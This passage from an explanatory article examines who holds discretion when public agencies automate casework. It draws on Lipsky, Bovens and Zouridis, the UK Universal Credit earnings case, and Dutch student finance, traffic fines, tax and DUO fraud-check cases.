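# From street-level to system-level bureaucracy, and quasi-automation: who decides when officials work through computer systems

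## Officials, discretion and the agencies that decide cases in bulk

Tax offices, benefit agencies and licensing authorities decide citizens' cases individually, and together they make millions of these decisions a year. The law rarely determines every outcome. It leaves officials discretion, meaning the freedom to choose between outcomes, or between readings of a rule, in a particular case. For much of the twentieth century, fairly junior staff who met the applicant or held the file exercised this discretion. Since the 1960s, agencies have moved more and more of this casework into computer systems, and scholars of law and public administration disagree about what happened to the choices staff used to make.

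The Dutch student grant shows the change well because one agency handled it in three quite different ways. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced its history in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. In the early 1960s an official at the education ministry judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough to deserve help, and set an amount, which a superior then approved. If the parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, the official estimated its income. He might telephone the student or ask the dean about her progress. He might give a girl less than a boy, on the ground that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford his own education.

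By the early 1980s a computer proposed a decision on each application. The official was still formally responsible for the assessment and could reject the proposal, but in practice he pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 statute then laid down the assessment in elaborate detail, and the official's approval was no longer needed. Clerks typed in the student's form, the computer made and printed the decision, and a person considered the case only if the student lodged an objection. Later the clerks' role also began to disappear, since students could enter their own data and the agency could draw on the tax authority's income records.

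Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of agency. They call the old kind a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases through a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, computer systems decide routine cases with no official involved.

### The official at the front desk

The phrase "street-level" comes from American political science. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) applied it to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and legal-aid lawyers. He argued that these employees make policy, and that the conditions of their work leave them little alternative. Most analysts of the time assumed that they more or less did what their superiors told them.

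Lipsky saw that detailed rules still left officials in American welfare departments with much to decide. The regulations were so extensive and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic of them and had to choose among the rest. Police officers also had to choose whom to arrest, because they could not arrest everyone they saw committing an infraction. The purposes behind the welfare rules gave staff no firmer guidance. Congress never settled whether welfare existed to support people's incomes or to reduce their dependency, so the offices that ran the programme faced the same conflict.

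Scarcity then forces officials to make choices that no rule covers. A legal-aid lawyer might have 80 to 100 clients but be working actively on only about a dozen of their cases, and no regulation specified which ones. An observer found that one American court spent a minute or less on each of 72 per cent of its cases. More money does not solve the problem, Lipsky argued, because demand for a free public service rises to meet the supply. He compared it to the Long Island Expressway, where every new lane drew enough new drivers to bring back the traffic jam. Managers find it hard to measure how well a teacher or a social worker has done, and most clients cannot go elsewhere, so neither group has much control over the worker's choices.

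Workers cope by inventing shortcuts. They sort clients into types, put some files at the bottom of the pile and save their effort for the cases they think are worth it. Across a whole office, these habits determine who gets what. In this sense, frontline decisions and routines, in Lipsky's words, "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

His best illustration is a failed reform at the Boston Housing Authority. In December 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, the authority adopted a rule meant to stop staff from choosing which project an applicant was offered. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused all the offers went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees objected, particularly on behalf of the elderly poor whites they had traditionally favoured, and in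 practice staff continued to decide how applicants were treated. They read the rule's exceptions very generously when it suited them, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and "lost" other people's files. Project managers failed to report vacancies, or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst flats.

Lipsky drew his cases from American cities of the 1960s and 1970s, and he offered his theory as an account of central tendencies, with exceptions. A welfare office in a small, stable city with adequate staff and an agreed purpose might behave differently. Some officials who meet the public also have little discretion, such as a police officer who processes gun permits. These differences matter in judging the effect of computers. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", although the Dutch grants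 office had by then used computers for some fifteen years. But he was thinking of teaching, nursing, policing and judging, whereas Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether anything similar would happen in classrooms or on patrol.

### The quarrel over discretion

People feared arbitrary treatment by officials long before computers. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Bovens and Zouridis quote, warned in 1960 of "a self-willed and uncontrollable apparatus before which the individual is helpless". The remarks about sewing and the car are small examples of such treatment. Two students of equal means could receive different grants because an official held certain views about girls or happened to see the car through the window. In *When the State Meets the Street*, a work of political theory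 about frontline officials, Zacka (2017) writes that people also reasonably fear personal domination, bias and corruption.

A separate complaint is that unelected officials make policy, which they can do even when they treat cases consistently. The Boston housing staff were fairly consistent in whom they favoured, but the preference was their own and went against the policy their agency had adopted. If Lipsky is right that frontline routines amount to the policy, voters who replace their legislators may change policy less than they expect.

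States responded by placing checks on officials. Bovens and Zouridis list Dutch examples: a superior's signature, review by legal staff before a decision goes out, a citizen's right to object, and easy access to an administrative court. All of these checks apply to decisions in individual cases.

The argument for keeping discretion rests on individual justice, the idea that a decision should fit the circumstances of the person it affects. Lipsky pointed out that people are always more than the age, address and income on the form, and that an official who treats them alike can see that this is unfair. His example is doctors in American veterans' hospitals, where the rules restricted care to inpatients, except for tests and treatment before an expected admission. Very few of the patients treated under this exception were ever admitted. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care openly,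 use of the exception fell sharply, in one hospital from 122 patients to 73 within five months. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been pretending to expect admissions so that they could give people the treatment they needed.

A harder case comes from New York, where Governor Nelson Rockefeller's drug law imposed severe mandatory sentences on dealers, including life imprisonment for an addict on methadone who occasionally sold a dose. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, charged such people with lesser offences whose penalties he thought fitting, and newspaper editorials praised him. Yet the legislature had written the law to take that choice away from the courts. Kuh and the Boston housing clerks both used their discretion to defeat a policy they disagreed with, so anyone who admires him and deplores them needs a reason other than the use of discretion itself.

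Zacka argues more generally that no rulebook could settle every case, even in principle. An agency has to be efficient, fair, responsive to need and respectful, and these demands often conflict. Legislators can settle some of these conflicts in advance, but if they try to settle all of them, they prejudge cases nobody has seen yet. Zacka spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first morning, at the start of the heating-assistance season, he had to turn away everyone who came without an appointment. That afternoon, a case manager whose client had not shown up told him to come and see her if he thought someone in the waiting room needed a meeting. She did not define need, so he had to use his own judgment about whom to put forward.

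Officials must treat everyone equally under rules fixed beforehand and must also respond to each person, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses Lipsky's phrase for this predicament, the "essential paradox". Reformers have tended to alternate between these two aims. Lipsky describes schools that brought in programmed learning materials to free teachers for the pupils who needed them most, and critics who later faulted the materials because pupils no longer got a teacher's response to their work.

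### Rules, standards and the systems that apply them

Lawyers discuss the same tension as a choice between rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as attaching a determinate legal result to one or more triggering facts, and gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. Under a standard, drivers would have to go no faster than is reasonable in the conditions, and a police officer or a court would decide what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Because a rule is settled in advance, it fits some cases badly. A limit of 65 penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road, but not one doing 60 in fog.

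Kaplow also separated this question from how complicated a law is. A benefit formula with four hundred conditions is still a rule, and a computer can apply it far more easily than it can apply the word "reasonable".

Bovens and Zouridis, following the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, divide statutes into if/then programmes and goal-oriented ones. An if/then law for student grants might provide that if an applicant studies full time and her parents earn less than a set sum, she receives a set amount. A goal-oriented law names the interests at stake and leaves the official to weigh them, as when a child-protection statute requires a social worker to consider both the child's safety and the value of keeping the family together. Programmers can turn an if/then law into a decision tree almost clause by clause, which they can't do with a goal-oriented law. Bovens and Zouridis expected automation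 to advance most easily where the law already took the if/then form, the cases were numerous and the agency was centralised.

An if/then condition can still contain a standard, however. Dutch officials sometimes had to judge whether a student's parents were unwilling to pay their share, because the answer affected the size of the grant. "Unwilling" is open to interpretation, so before a computer can apply the condition, somebody has to decide what will count (a written refusal, say, or two years without contact), which turns the standard into a rule. Whoever specifies the software makes this judgement for every student at once, instead of an official making it for each student.

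A rule-based system of this sort follows instructions that people wrote, so a programmer can in principle trace any outcome back to specific instructions. Other systems apply patterns learned from data, such as the predictive models that Green says some child-services workers use when choosing which families to investigate for neglect or abuse. Nobody has to write a rule saying that a particular combination of facts makes a family a risk. The developers choose the past records and the outcome they want to predict, and a training procedure calculates how much weight to give each fact. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do, but also a record of high error rates among the tools that courts, police forces and welfare agencies have used.

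A system only advises if the official using it has the authority to depart from its output, whatever technique the system uses. A judge who receives a risk score for a defendant before trial may follow the score or ignore it. The grants official of the early 1980s formally had the same choice, although his computer applied rules about income rather than predicting anyone's conduct.

Researchers disagree about two questions. The first is who exercises discretion when an agency moves its casework into a computer system. Bovens and Zouridis say it passes to the people who design the system, while others find that front-line officials still have plenty of it, or attribute it to the machine-learning model. The second is whether an official decides anything if he approves nearly all of the system's proposals without forming his own view, even though he is formally responsible and free to reject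 them. The technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner named this arrangement quasi-automation.

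## The view that discretion passes to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis argue that when casework is automated, discretion passes from the officials who used to weigh each application to the people who turn the statute into software. These designers decide which definition to use, what a vague term will mean and how one process connects to another. On this view, they are the real successors of the officials Lipsky described, although they may never see an individual case.

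### Three kinds of agency compared

The argument starts from a comparison of street-level, screen-level and system-level agencies on six points.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Supports officials | Leads the process | Decides |
| Functions of the technology | Recording data | Assessing cases, moving them along a virtual assembly line | Carrying out and controlling the work, communicating with citizens |
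| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Boundaries | Strict towards other organisations | Strict inside the agency and towards others | Fluid inside the agency and towards others |
| Legal regime | Open, ample discretion, one legal framework | Detailed, little discretion, one legal framework | Detailed, no discretion in execution, exchange between areas of law |

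In the first of the three stages, the computer stores the applicant's details and prints letters. By the third, it runs the whole process, from collecting the data to sending out the decision.

In the entries for human involvement, "none" applies only to routine cases, since a specialised official still examines the file when a citizen complains or objects. "Partial" covers both the grants official who could still refuse the computer's proposal and the clerks who later only typed in forms. Bovens and Zouridis treat both as part of the screen-level stage, so readers can't tell from that label whether anyone had the authority to decide.

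As case managers disappear, the managers who oversee the processing of forms become the most important staff, followed later by the designers. Bovens and Zouridis expected a mature system-level agency to employ only three groups: the designers, with the lawyers and system managers who work beside them; the managers who control production; and a smaller staff who answer the public's questions and handle objections. "Designers" here includes both programmers and the legal policy staff who help decide how the software will apply the statute.

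Boundaries between agencies loosen because they exchange data. If a grants office takes incomes from the tax authority, it is more efficient for both to use the same definition of income, and whoever aligns the definitions may change what some students receive. The last row, on the legal regime, follows from the others. A detailed law leaves no room for choice in individual cases, although the designers had plenty when they built the system.

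### How automating one step standardises the rest

The Dutch grants office first used computers for modest tasks, such as storing information and printing officials' decisions. Printing decisions required templates, which worked only if the agency sorted its possible decisions into fixed categories. These categories let officials assess more and more cases by a standard method. The agency then knew exactly which facts it needed, so it could standardise data collection too. The form had no place to record what a dean said about a student, which officials had once telephoned to ask.

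Each step left officials less choice than the one before, until they could only accept or reject what the computer proposed. Detailed legislation came late, in 1986, and largely confirmed what the office was already doing. Bovens and Zouridis call the process insidious because politicians approved the budgets and amendments one by one but never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

The government was also extending grants to many more students, and the larger caseload would have pushed the office towards standard methods even without the computer. The Dutch history cannot show how much of the change came from the computer and how much from the caseload.

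Bovens and Zouridis did not expect every agency to change in this way. Besides a statute in if/then form, they thought it helped if the legal culture valued certainty and formal equality, as in continental western Europe, because lawmakers would then write the criteria and legitimate exceptions into the law. An agency also needs many similar cases and a central management that can benefit from economies of scale. If the same staff worked in many independent offices, there would be much less pressure to build a system. Even then, the change requires a dominant coalition of legal experts and system designers, supported by managers who care about efficiency.

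These conditions strengthen one another. A first computer system adds to the pressure to centralise the agency and formalise its law, and both changes make the next system easier to build. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher who finds detailed law and automated casework together may not be able to tell which produced the other. The original evidence came from two Dutch agencies, one for student finance and one for traffic fines, and from other scholars' reports of similar changes. The claim covers only large agencies that decide routine cases under a legal framework.

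### A vague term turned into code

In Bovens and Zouridis's one brief example of a designer's choice, the grants agency's software applied a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. There is a much fuller record for Universal Credit, Britain's monthly benefit for people on low incomes, because four working mothers challenged the way the government calculated their earnings. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal judges had some of the slides, submissions and emails from the planning of the system.

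At the time of the case, the department reduced a claimant's award by 63 per cent of her earnings above her work allowance, an amount that people with children or a limited capability for work could earn without any reduction. It therefore needed a monthly figure for her "earned income in respect of an assessment period". Under the regulations, the calculation is "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". Suppose a claimant's assessment period ends on Friday 29 June, and her employer pays her June wage that day because the 30th is a Saturday. The wording does not make it obvious whether the wage belongs to that period or the next one.

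Several design choices settled the matter, the first being the length of the period. Many older benefits used a week and tax credits used a year, but the department chose a month because about three-quarters of workers were paid monthly. That suited most people in work, but someone paid weekly would have four paydays in some periods and five in others.

The next choice was when the month should begin. In January 2012 the minister for welfare reform recorded that claimants on monthly wages should be able to align their period with their payday, even though their first period would then be longer or shorter than a month. After further work the department dropped the idea and started each claimant's period on the date of her claim. This rule was simple for the department, but it disadvantaged people who happened to apply close to their payday. The jobcentre had not warned any of the four women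 that the date mattered.

The department also chose to count money when it arrived. It could have assigned each wage to the month the claimant earned it, or averaged earnings over several months. Counting money on arrival helped claimants whose earnings suddenly fell, because their next award would rise to match. It also meant officials didn't have to work out which months a builder's lump sum or a salesman's bonus belonged to.

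The system took its earnings figures from employers' reports to the tax authority and recorded no earnings if no report came in. Automatic reports made it harder to conceal earnings, but they also made the award depend on the date payroll staff entered. In its guidance, the tax authority told employers to report the contractual payday even when they paid early. According to the claimants, if employers had followed this guidance, the problem would not have arisen for people whose contracts named the last day of the month.

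The designers also gave each period its own work allowance and did not let claimants carry an unused one forward. Officials had told the minister that the computer might flag large swings in earnings for someone to investigate, but the designers left out this possible safeguard.

Together these choices cost some claimants money whenever a weekend or bank holiday moved their payday. For a mother who earned £800 a month in 2018, when the allowance was £192, the department deducted £383 twice, or £766 in all, if one wage fell in each of two periods. If both wages fell in the first period, it deducted £887 and then nothing, leaving her permanently £121 worse off. A claimant whose period began on the last day of the month and whose contractual payday was the same day missed the allowance four times in 2018.

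In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a commentary on the case, Meers puts the loss from four such shifts at £1,168 a year at 2020 rates, the total of four unused allowances of £292. The benefit lost was nearer £736, because the department deducted only 63 per cent of earnings above the allowance. The monthly swings did further harm. Katie Stewart's award was £1,418 for one period and £219 for another. Claire Woods had to use food banks, while her sister, whose period began on the 15th, did not have the problem. Possibly 85,000 claimants were in the same position as the four women.

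In 2019 a lower court held that the words "in respect of" obliged the Department for Work and Pensions to make an adjustment when a wage plainly related to a different period. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading, partly because Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation without an official having to judge what each payment was for. But it ruled that refusing to make any exception for these claimants was irrational. The government's lawyer had conceded that the effect on them was arbitrary and served no policy. The government's main defence was the need for simple, automated rules, and one of its witnesses estimated that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million. In October 2020 the department told Parliament that it had laid regulations allowing it to move a wage from one period to another.

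The case supports the claim that design decisions can change the incomes of tens of thousands of people. It gives weaker support to the claim that technical staff make these decisions alone, because policy officials and a minister took part in several of them. The judges also found no evidence that anyone had drawn the minister's attention to early paydays. Much of the harm came from a combination of choices whose effect nobody seems to have considered, which is discretion only in an unusual sense. The software's requirements also helped to determine how the Court of Appeal read the law.

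In other studies, technical staff make legal choices more directly. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines French housing benefit. The researchers could not obtain the source code, so they rebuilt the calculation and interviewed the ministry staff who write housing law. They identified three kinds of small choice that developers had made without anyone noticing, which they call imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". *When logic lays down the law* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about the regulation of tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The regulation was often unclear, so the programmers who automated its enforcement ended up deciding what was legal.

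Even a speed limit, the standard example of a clear rule, leaves some room for discretion. Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, and Robohub reported that the task raised unexpected questions.

### Equal treatment, unelected legislators and rigid rules

Bovens and Zouridis thought that Hayek and other critics of arbitrary officials should welcome automation, because an official's likes and dislikes could no longer affect a grant or a fine. They also cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system (software that applies coded legal rules) supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system supported only part of the decision, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level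 bureaucracy, which keeps a human in the process, might be the worst of the three constitutionally.

The first worry Bovens and Zouridis raise is that system designers in effect legislate. An ordinary legal dispute is about whether an official applied a general rule correctly to one person, but a designer drafts the general rule. Their concern is therefore democratic control, and they ask who checks the designers and to whom the designers answer.

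Agencies have always written internal rules for their staff, but under Dutch law an official had to consider in every case whether to apply such a policy rule or depart from it. When the rule is built into software and no official handles the case, nobody considers whether to depart from it.

Publishing the code would only partly address the worry. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that an agency can explain exactly how its program works without explaining why the programmer read the law that way. If a private contractor wrote the program, a conflict of interest may also go unnoticed. Mistakes also matter. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) attributes the typical failures of the systems that decide eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California to wrongly coded rules or to distortions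 of policy in the software.

The second worry is rigidity. People usually call a decision arbitrary when an official has played favourites. Bovens and Zouridis argue that a decision can also be arbitrary because it ignores a fact that plainly matters, as when a driver must pay the full fine although the traffic sign was missing. This limits the gain in equal treatment. Universal Credit treated everyone with the same recorded data identically, but only by the measure its designers had chosen. Danielle Johnson, one of the four women, could not understand why she received so much less than someone in her exact position who had applied on a different day. The remedies Bovens and Zouridis suggest include parliamentary review of such systems, hardship clauses and public access to the decision rules.

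### Chains, small teams and data analysts

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, restated the thesis after nearly two decades of further automation. They still place discretion with system builders, but this group has grown and its work has changed.

Agencies now form chains, in which one agency's decision becomes another's data. For example, other agencies use the Dutch tax authority's figure for a person's income to calculate means-tested payments. Developers help decide which systems to link, and agencies sometimes reuse data whose meaning only approximately matches what they need. Errors pass from one agency to the next and are hard to undo. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete the code for a decision that the agency had withdrawn, and could only attach a note saying that it was wrong.

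After several expensive failures with very large systems, some agencies also changed how they develop software, turning to small teams that make frequent, limited changes. The agency that collects Dutch traffic fines put its developers in a separate building, within walking distance of the main operation, and left them free to think up new applications. Managers decide which proposals to adopt, but they choose from a list the developers have drawn up. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that the discretion of such developers has probably increased since 2000.

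Data analysts are the newest group. They search the agency's records for patterns and use these patterns to suggest which tax returns to examine, which debts are worth pursuing or how to nudge citizens towards a desired behaviour. They may never touch the rules that determine how much tax a person owes, but their choices affect who comes under suspicion.

This changes the position of the officials who remain. A Dutch tax inspector may still have real discretion over a small firm's return, but software or an analyst's risk criteria determine whether the return reaches him. He sees the cases that the system cannot process and those that it flags as doubtful. If the system wrongly passes a return as routine, he never sees it and cannot use the discretion the law gives him. Zouridis and colleagues observe something similar in policing, where algorithms can determine where officers go, but they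 make no general claim about police forces, schools or courts.

They concede that, where the law is complex, officials can still influence an outcome through the information they enter. Ministers and senior managers also keep their formal authority, since they must approve any new link between agencies or new use of data. How much control this gives them in practice is uncertain. Zouridis and colleagues cite a Dutch parliamentary inquiry as evidence that politicians' control over IT specialists remained quite limited, but they acknowledge that nobody had systematically studied whether democratic checks on developers had become stronger.

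## Four Dutch agencies behind the thesis

The evidence that discretion passes to system designers comes mostly from four Dutch schemes. Bovens and Zouridis described student finance and traffic fines in 2002. The legal scholar Marlies van Eck later studied child benefit and income tax, and Bovens, Zouridis and van Eck used her cases when they restated the thesis in 2020. Official inquiries have since found serious faults in two of the schemes, and these findings are a harder test of the thesis than the original accounts.

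### Student finance

In the early 1960s, grants officials could count a car or a girl's sewing against a student, partly because the education ministry regarded a scholarship as a favour. Since studying was voluntary, the ministry felt free to decide whether to pay for it. The applicants were also more or less the same each year, and most officials knew the ones they dealt with.

The ministry installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than approve computer-generated proposals. When the Student Finance Act came into force in 1986, the ministry's grants directorate became an independent agency, the Informatiseringsbank. Form processors replaced the officials who had assessed applications. A few officials of the earlier type remained in the department that handled objections and appeals.

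By the mid-1990s students were complaining about the new agency in large numbers, and its staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Managers concluded that focusing on forms had damaged the service. Each scheme had its own computer system, so the same student could appear in several. Around 1996 the agency reorganised again and began to build one system for all its schemes, connected to the tax authority's income data and the municipalities' personal records. The last step towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which students entered their own data, was therefore partly an attempt to fix problems that earlier automation had caused.

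### Traffic fines

Until 1990 speeding was handled under criminal law, and several people might judge a single offence. A police officer who stopped a driver could let him off with a warning. A ticket was formally an offer to settle, and paying it ended the matter. If the driver ignored the ticket, a prosecutor reviewed the case and usually proposed a higher sum, but could also lower it or drop the prosecution. After that the case went to a judge, who almost always imposed a fine. The officer, the prosecutor and the judge could all ask why the driver had been speeding, whether he had done it before and whether he had endangered anyone.

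If an offender still refused to pay, little usually happened. According to van der Hulst's 2016 article on how the Dutch state collects traffic fines, *De inningspraktijk bij verkeersboetes, rijp voor verandering*, more than 80 per cent of offenders ignored the summons to court and then left the fine unpaid. The police and prosecutors had begun to computerise their records in the late 1970s, but this did not affect how they judged cases.

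In 1990 a new statute moved minor traffic offences into administrative law, and the government introduced a large information system. A camera now photographs the number plate, police clerks load the data, and computers at the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB) issue the fine. The amount depends only on the offence. CJIB's staff check addresses and deal with payments that the computer cannot process. Nobody considers the circumstances unless the driver appeals to a prosecutor. In the early years the notice did not give a telephone number, because the agency was not supposed to be accessible to the public.

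The reform also made the fine final if the driver does nothing, whereas under the old law he had a good chance of escaping payment. To reach a judge, he must first appeal to the prosecutor and then deposit the amount of the fine.

Bovens and Zouridis write that not even a missing traffic sign could reduce the fine, but van der Hulst reads the law as leaving some discretion on appeal. The police may not depart from the tariff, but a prosecutor or judge hearing an appeal may reduce the fine if special circumstances justify it. Having little money is not enough on its own.

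Street-level officials lost some of their discretion to politicians rather than system designers, at least over the size of fines. The legislature had set a fixed fine for each offence in an annex to the statute. Ministers later raised the fines several times, partly to bring in revenue, and parliament agreed each time.

### Child benefit and income tax

Van Eck studied these two schemes in 2015 and 2016, when both were much more automated than student finance had been in 2002. Zouridis and colleagues describe how child benefit works in a standard case. The parents register the birth with their municipality, which enters it in a national database of personal records. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit, receives the data automatically, and its computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77 per cent of cases. Officials decided the rest,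 either because the system had marked them as a possible fraud risk or because they had an international element and the database lacked the necessary facts.

After that, the scheme is largely automatic. The amount changes when the child turns six and twelve, and rises when a brother or sister is born. Parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it. Just under two million people claimed the benefit in 2014.

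Most of the work on income tax takes place before the tax authority is involved. Employers' payroll software calculates and withholds tax on wages. The figures for each employee then pass through the Employee Insurance Agency to the tax authority, which uses them to pre-fill the annual return. The taxpayer checks the return, corrects it if necessary and signs it digitally. The authority's computer decides about 90 per cent of some 11 million returns a year, and fraud-risk rules select the rest for an official. Roughly 3.5 million more people pay tax on their wages without having to file a return.

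Even at 90 per cent, officials handle about 1.1 million returns a year. These probably include a large share of the difficult ones, since the rules are meant to find returns that may be wrong. The percentages measure how rarely an official decides a case, but not how much of the hard judgement the computer has taken over.

### How errors travel

Both schemes supply other agencies with data. The tax authority's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and the Social Insurance Bank's decision on child benefit prompts another agency's computer to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement.

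Suppose an employer's software reports too high a wage for a shop assistant. The figure appears on her pre-filled tax return and, if she misses the error, becomes her official income. The student finance agency may then use it to calculate her son's grant, and another agency to calculate her supplement. Both amounts would be too low, even though each agency applied its own rules correctly.

Zouridis and colleagues give several reasons why such errors are hard to undo. The receiving agency usually accepts the data without checking them. It expects the citizen to report any mistake, but the procedure for correcting personal data does not always work. An agency can legally correct an error by changing its decision retroactively, but most of the computer systems have difficulty doing this. Stopping to correct an error can also delay another agency that is waiting for the data.

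In both of van Eck's cases, the decision rules were almost impossible to trace. The programs were old, and staff had added to them for years. Even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. This complicates the claim that designers now hold the discretion. Somebody must once have chosen each rule, but the present staff cannot easily find those choices to review them.

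ProDemos' *Uitwerking Casus voor docenten* (2022), a text for teachers, summarises the case of a woman caught in an error involving the vehicle registry, CJIB and the tax authority. The agencies had written to her because a surname and a fictitious date of birth matched. When she complained, each agency checked only whether its own system contained a mistake. The Nationale ombudsman, who investigates how Dutch public bodies treat citizens, upheld her complaint and said the agencies should have found a solution together.

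### Detention for unpaid fines

A driver who missed the first deadline for paying an automated fine owed 50 per cent more, and missing a second deadline brought a further increase of 100 per cent. If the state still could not recover the money, it could take away his driving licence or the use of his car for up to four weeks. It could also detain him for up to a week per offence. The detention was meant to make him pay, so he still owed the fine when he came out.

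By the mid-2010s, the state was imposing more than 8 million traffic fines a year and used one of these measures in about 7 per cent of cases. Van der Hulst reports that prosecutors asked for detention more than 80,000 times a year and that judges granted about half of these requests.

Detention was formally the least automated part of the process, since a prosecutor had to request it and a judge had to summon the driver before authorising it. But prosecutors routinely requested it when earlier attempts to collect had failed, and they rarely told the judge anything about the driver's finances. Often the driver did not come to the hearing either. In 2015 the Nationale ombudsman's report *Gegijzeld door het systeem* ("Held hostage by the system") concluded that the state had wrongly detained people who could not afford their fines.

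Some judges had already started to refuse detention requests. In 2014 one judge heard the case of a woman who had spent four years trying, with help from a lawyer and the ombudsman, to remove her name from the registration of a scooter she no longer owned. The prosecutor had again requested her detention without mentioning any of this. Another woman kept receiving automatic fines for a car that the authorities had seized years earlier, because she could not change the registration. Both cases began with a wrong or outdated entry in a register, and nobody with the power to stop the process examined the facts until the case reached a judge.

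The lawmakers of 1990 had contributed to the problem by ruling out payment in instalments, because instalments had caused trouble in collecting criminal fines. In July 2015 the government allowed them for fines of €225 or more, and over 22,000 people used them in the first five months. It also told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that prosecutors and CJIB had begun that February to assess detention person by person.

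In the Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie's *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2016), the formal reply to the ombudsman, the state secretary accepted that detention should not be automatic and should not apply to people who want to pay but cannot. CJIB had started writing to debtors to ask whether they were unable to pay. The state secretary still held that debtors were primarily responsible for proving that they could not pay, and he refused to make attendance at the hearing compulsory because of the extra burden on the courts.

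Since 1 January 2020, the same principle has also been law for compensation that a criminal court orders an offender to pay. The Nationale ombudsman (2025) explains that the state may not detain offenders who make a plausible case that they are willing but unable to pay. It is unclear how often people are still detained in 2026 over traffic fines they cannot afford.

### The student finance agency's fraud checks

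Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, which gives others a reason to claim falsely that they have moved out. After trials that began in 2009, DUO, the agency that now runs student finance, used a risk-based method from 2012 to June 2023 to decide whose address to check. *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026), a motion by a member of parliament, lists the factors in the risk score as type of education, distance between addresses and age. Besides algorithms, DUO used home visits and conversations with neighbours, according to *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*, an article in the university newspaper Advalvas.

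In March 2024 the education minister concluded that the method had discriminated indirectly, putting some groups at a disadvantage without naming them as a criterion. Students with a migration background were among those disproportionately likely to be checked, according to the Ministerie van OCW's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024). The government apologised. In one case, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, according to the magazine LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. In November 2024 the government decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand resulting from the method since 2012, at a cost of €61 million.

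The state then also accepted liability for the harm. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), dated 2 April, acknowledges breaches of data-protection law, the ban on discrimination and, in the home visits, the right to privacy. DUO had selected almost 25,000 students for a visit. About 12,000 were visited but not penalised, and the state will offer each of them €500. It will offer each of the roughly 10,000 whom DUO penalised either €2,000 plus interest or an individual assessment of their losses. The minister expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030.

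Some of the money will go to students who really were living with their parents. The minister accepts this because DUO's decisions against them also rested on unlawfully obtained evidence. Boomsma objected to the €2,000 payments in a motion that April.

Cancelling the penalties is slow. DUO had to analyse all 10,000 files before it made the first refunds in September 2025. In June, the Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reported that some former students have moved and left no current address, others are behind on their student loans, and others had already won part of their case on objection. A cancelled penalty can also make someone retroactively eligible for a 2023 energy allowance, which DUO must also pay. The minister expects the last cancellations in 2028.

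Since June 2023 DUO has chosen students for checks at random and told them in advance that an inspector will come. It has also tried asking for a document such as a tenancy agreement, and will make this a regular step before any visit. A new procedure is due during the 2026/27 academic year. The Ministerie van OCW is also preparing a new risk model, although it lacks enough reliable data from past checks to validate one. But in June 2026 a state commission set up after the childcare benefits scandal advised public bodies to stop all data-driven profiling, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reported. The commission named DUO as an example of the danger.

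The fraud checks strongly support one part of the thesis. Whoever set the selection criteria influenced which of thousands of students came under suspicion, much as Zouridis and colleagues expected of data analysts. But they also wrote in 2020 that the prejudices of individual officials no longer affected who received public benefits. Even if that was true, it did not guarantee equal treatment, because DUO, the agency that had supplied their first example, was then using a discriminatory method. Street-level officials had not disappeared either. An inspector who visits a student's room and judges whether she lives there is doing the kind of work that the 2002 account said was vanishing from student finance.

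### What four favourable cases can show

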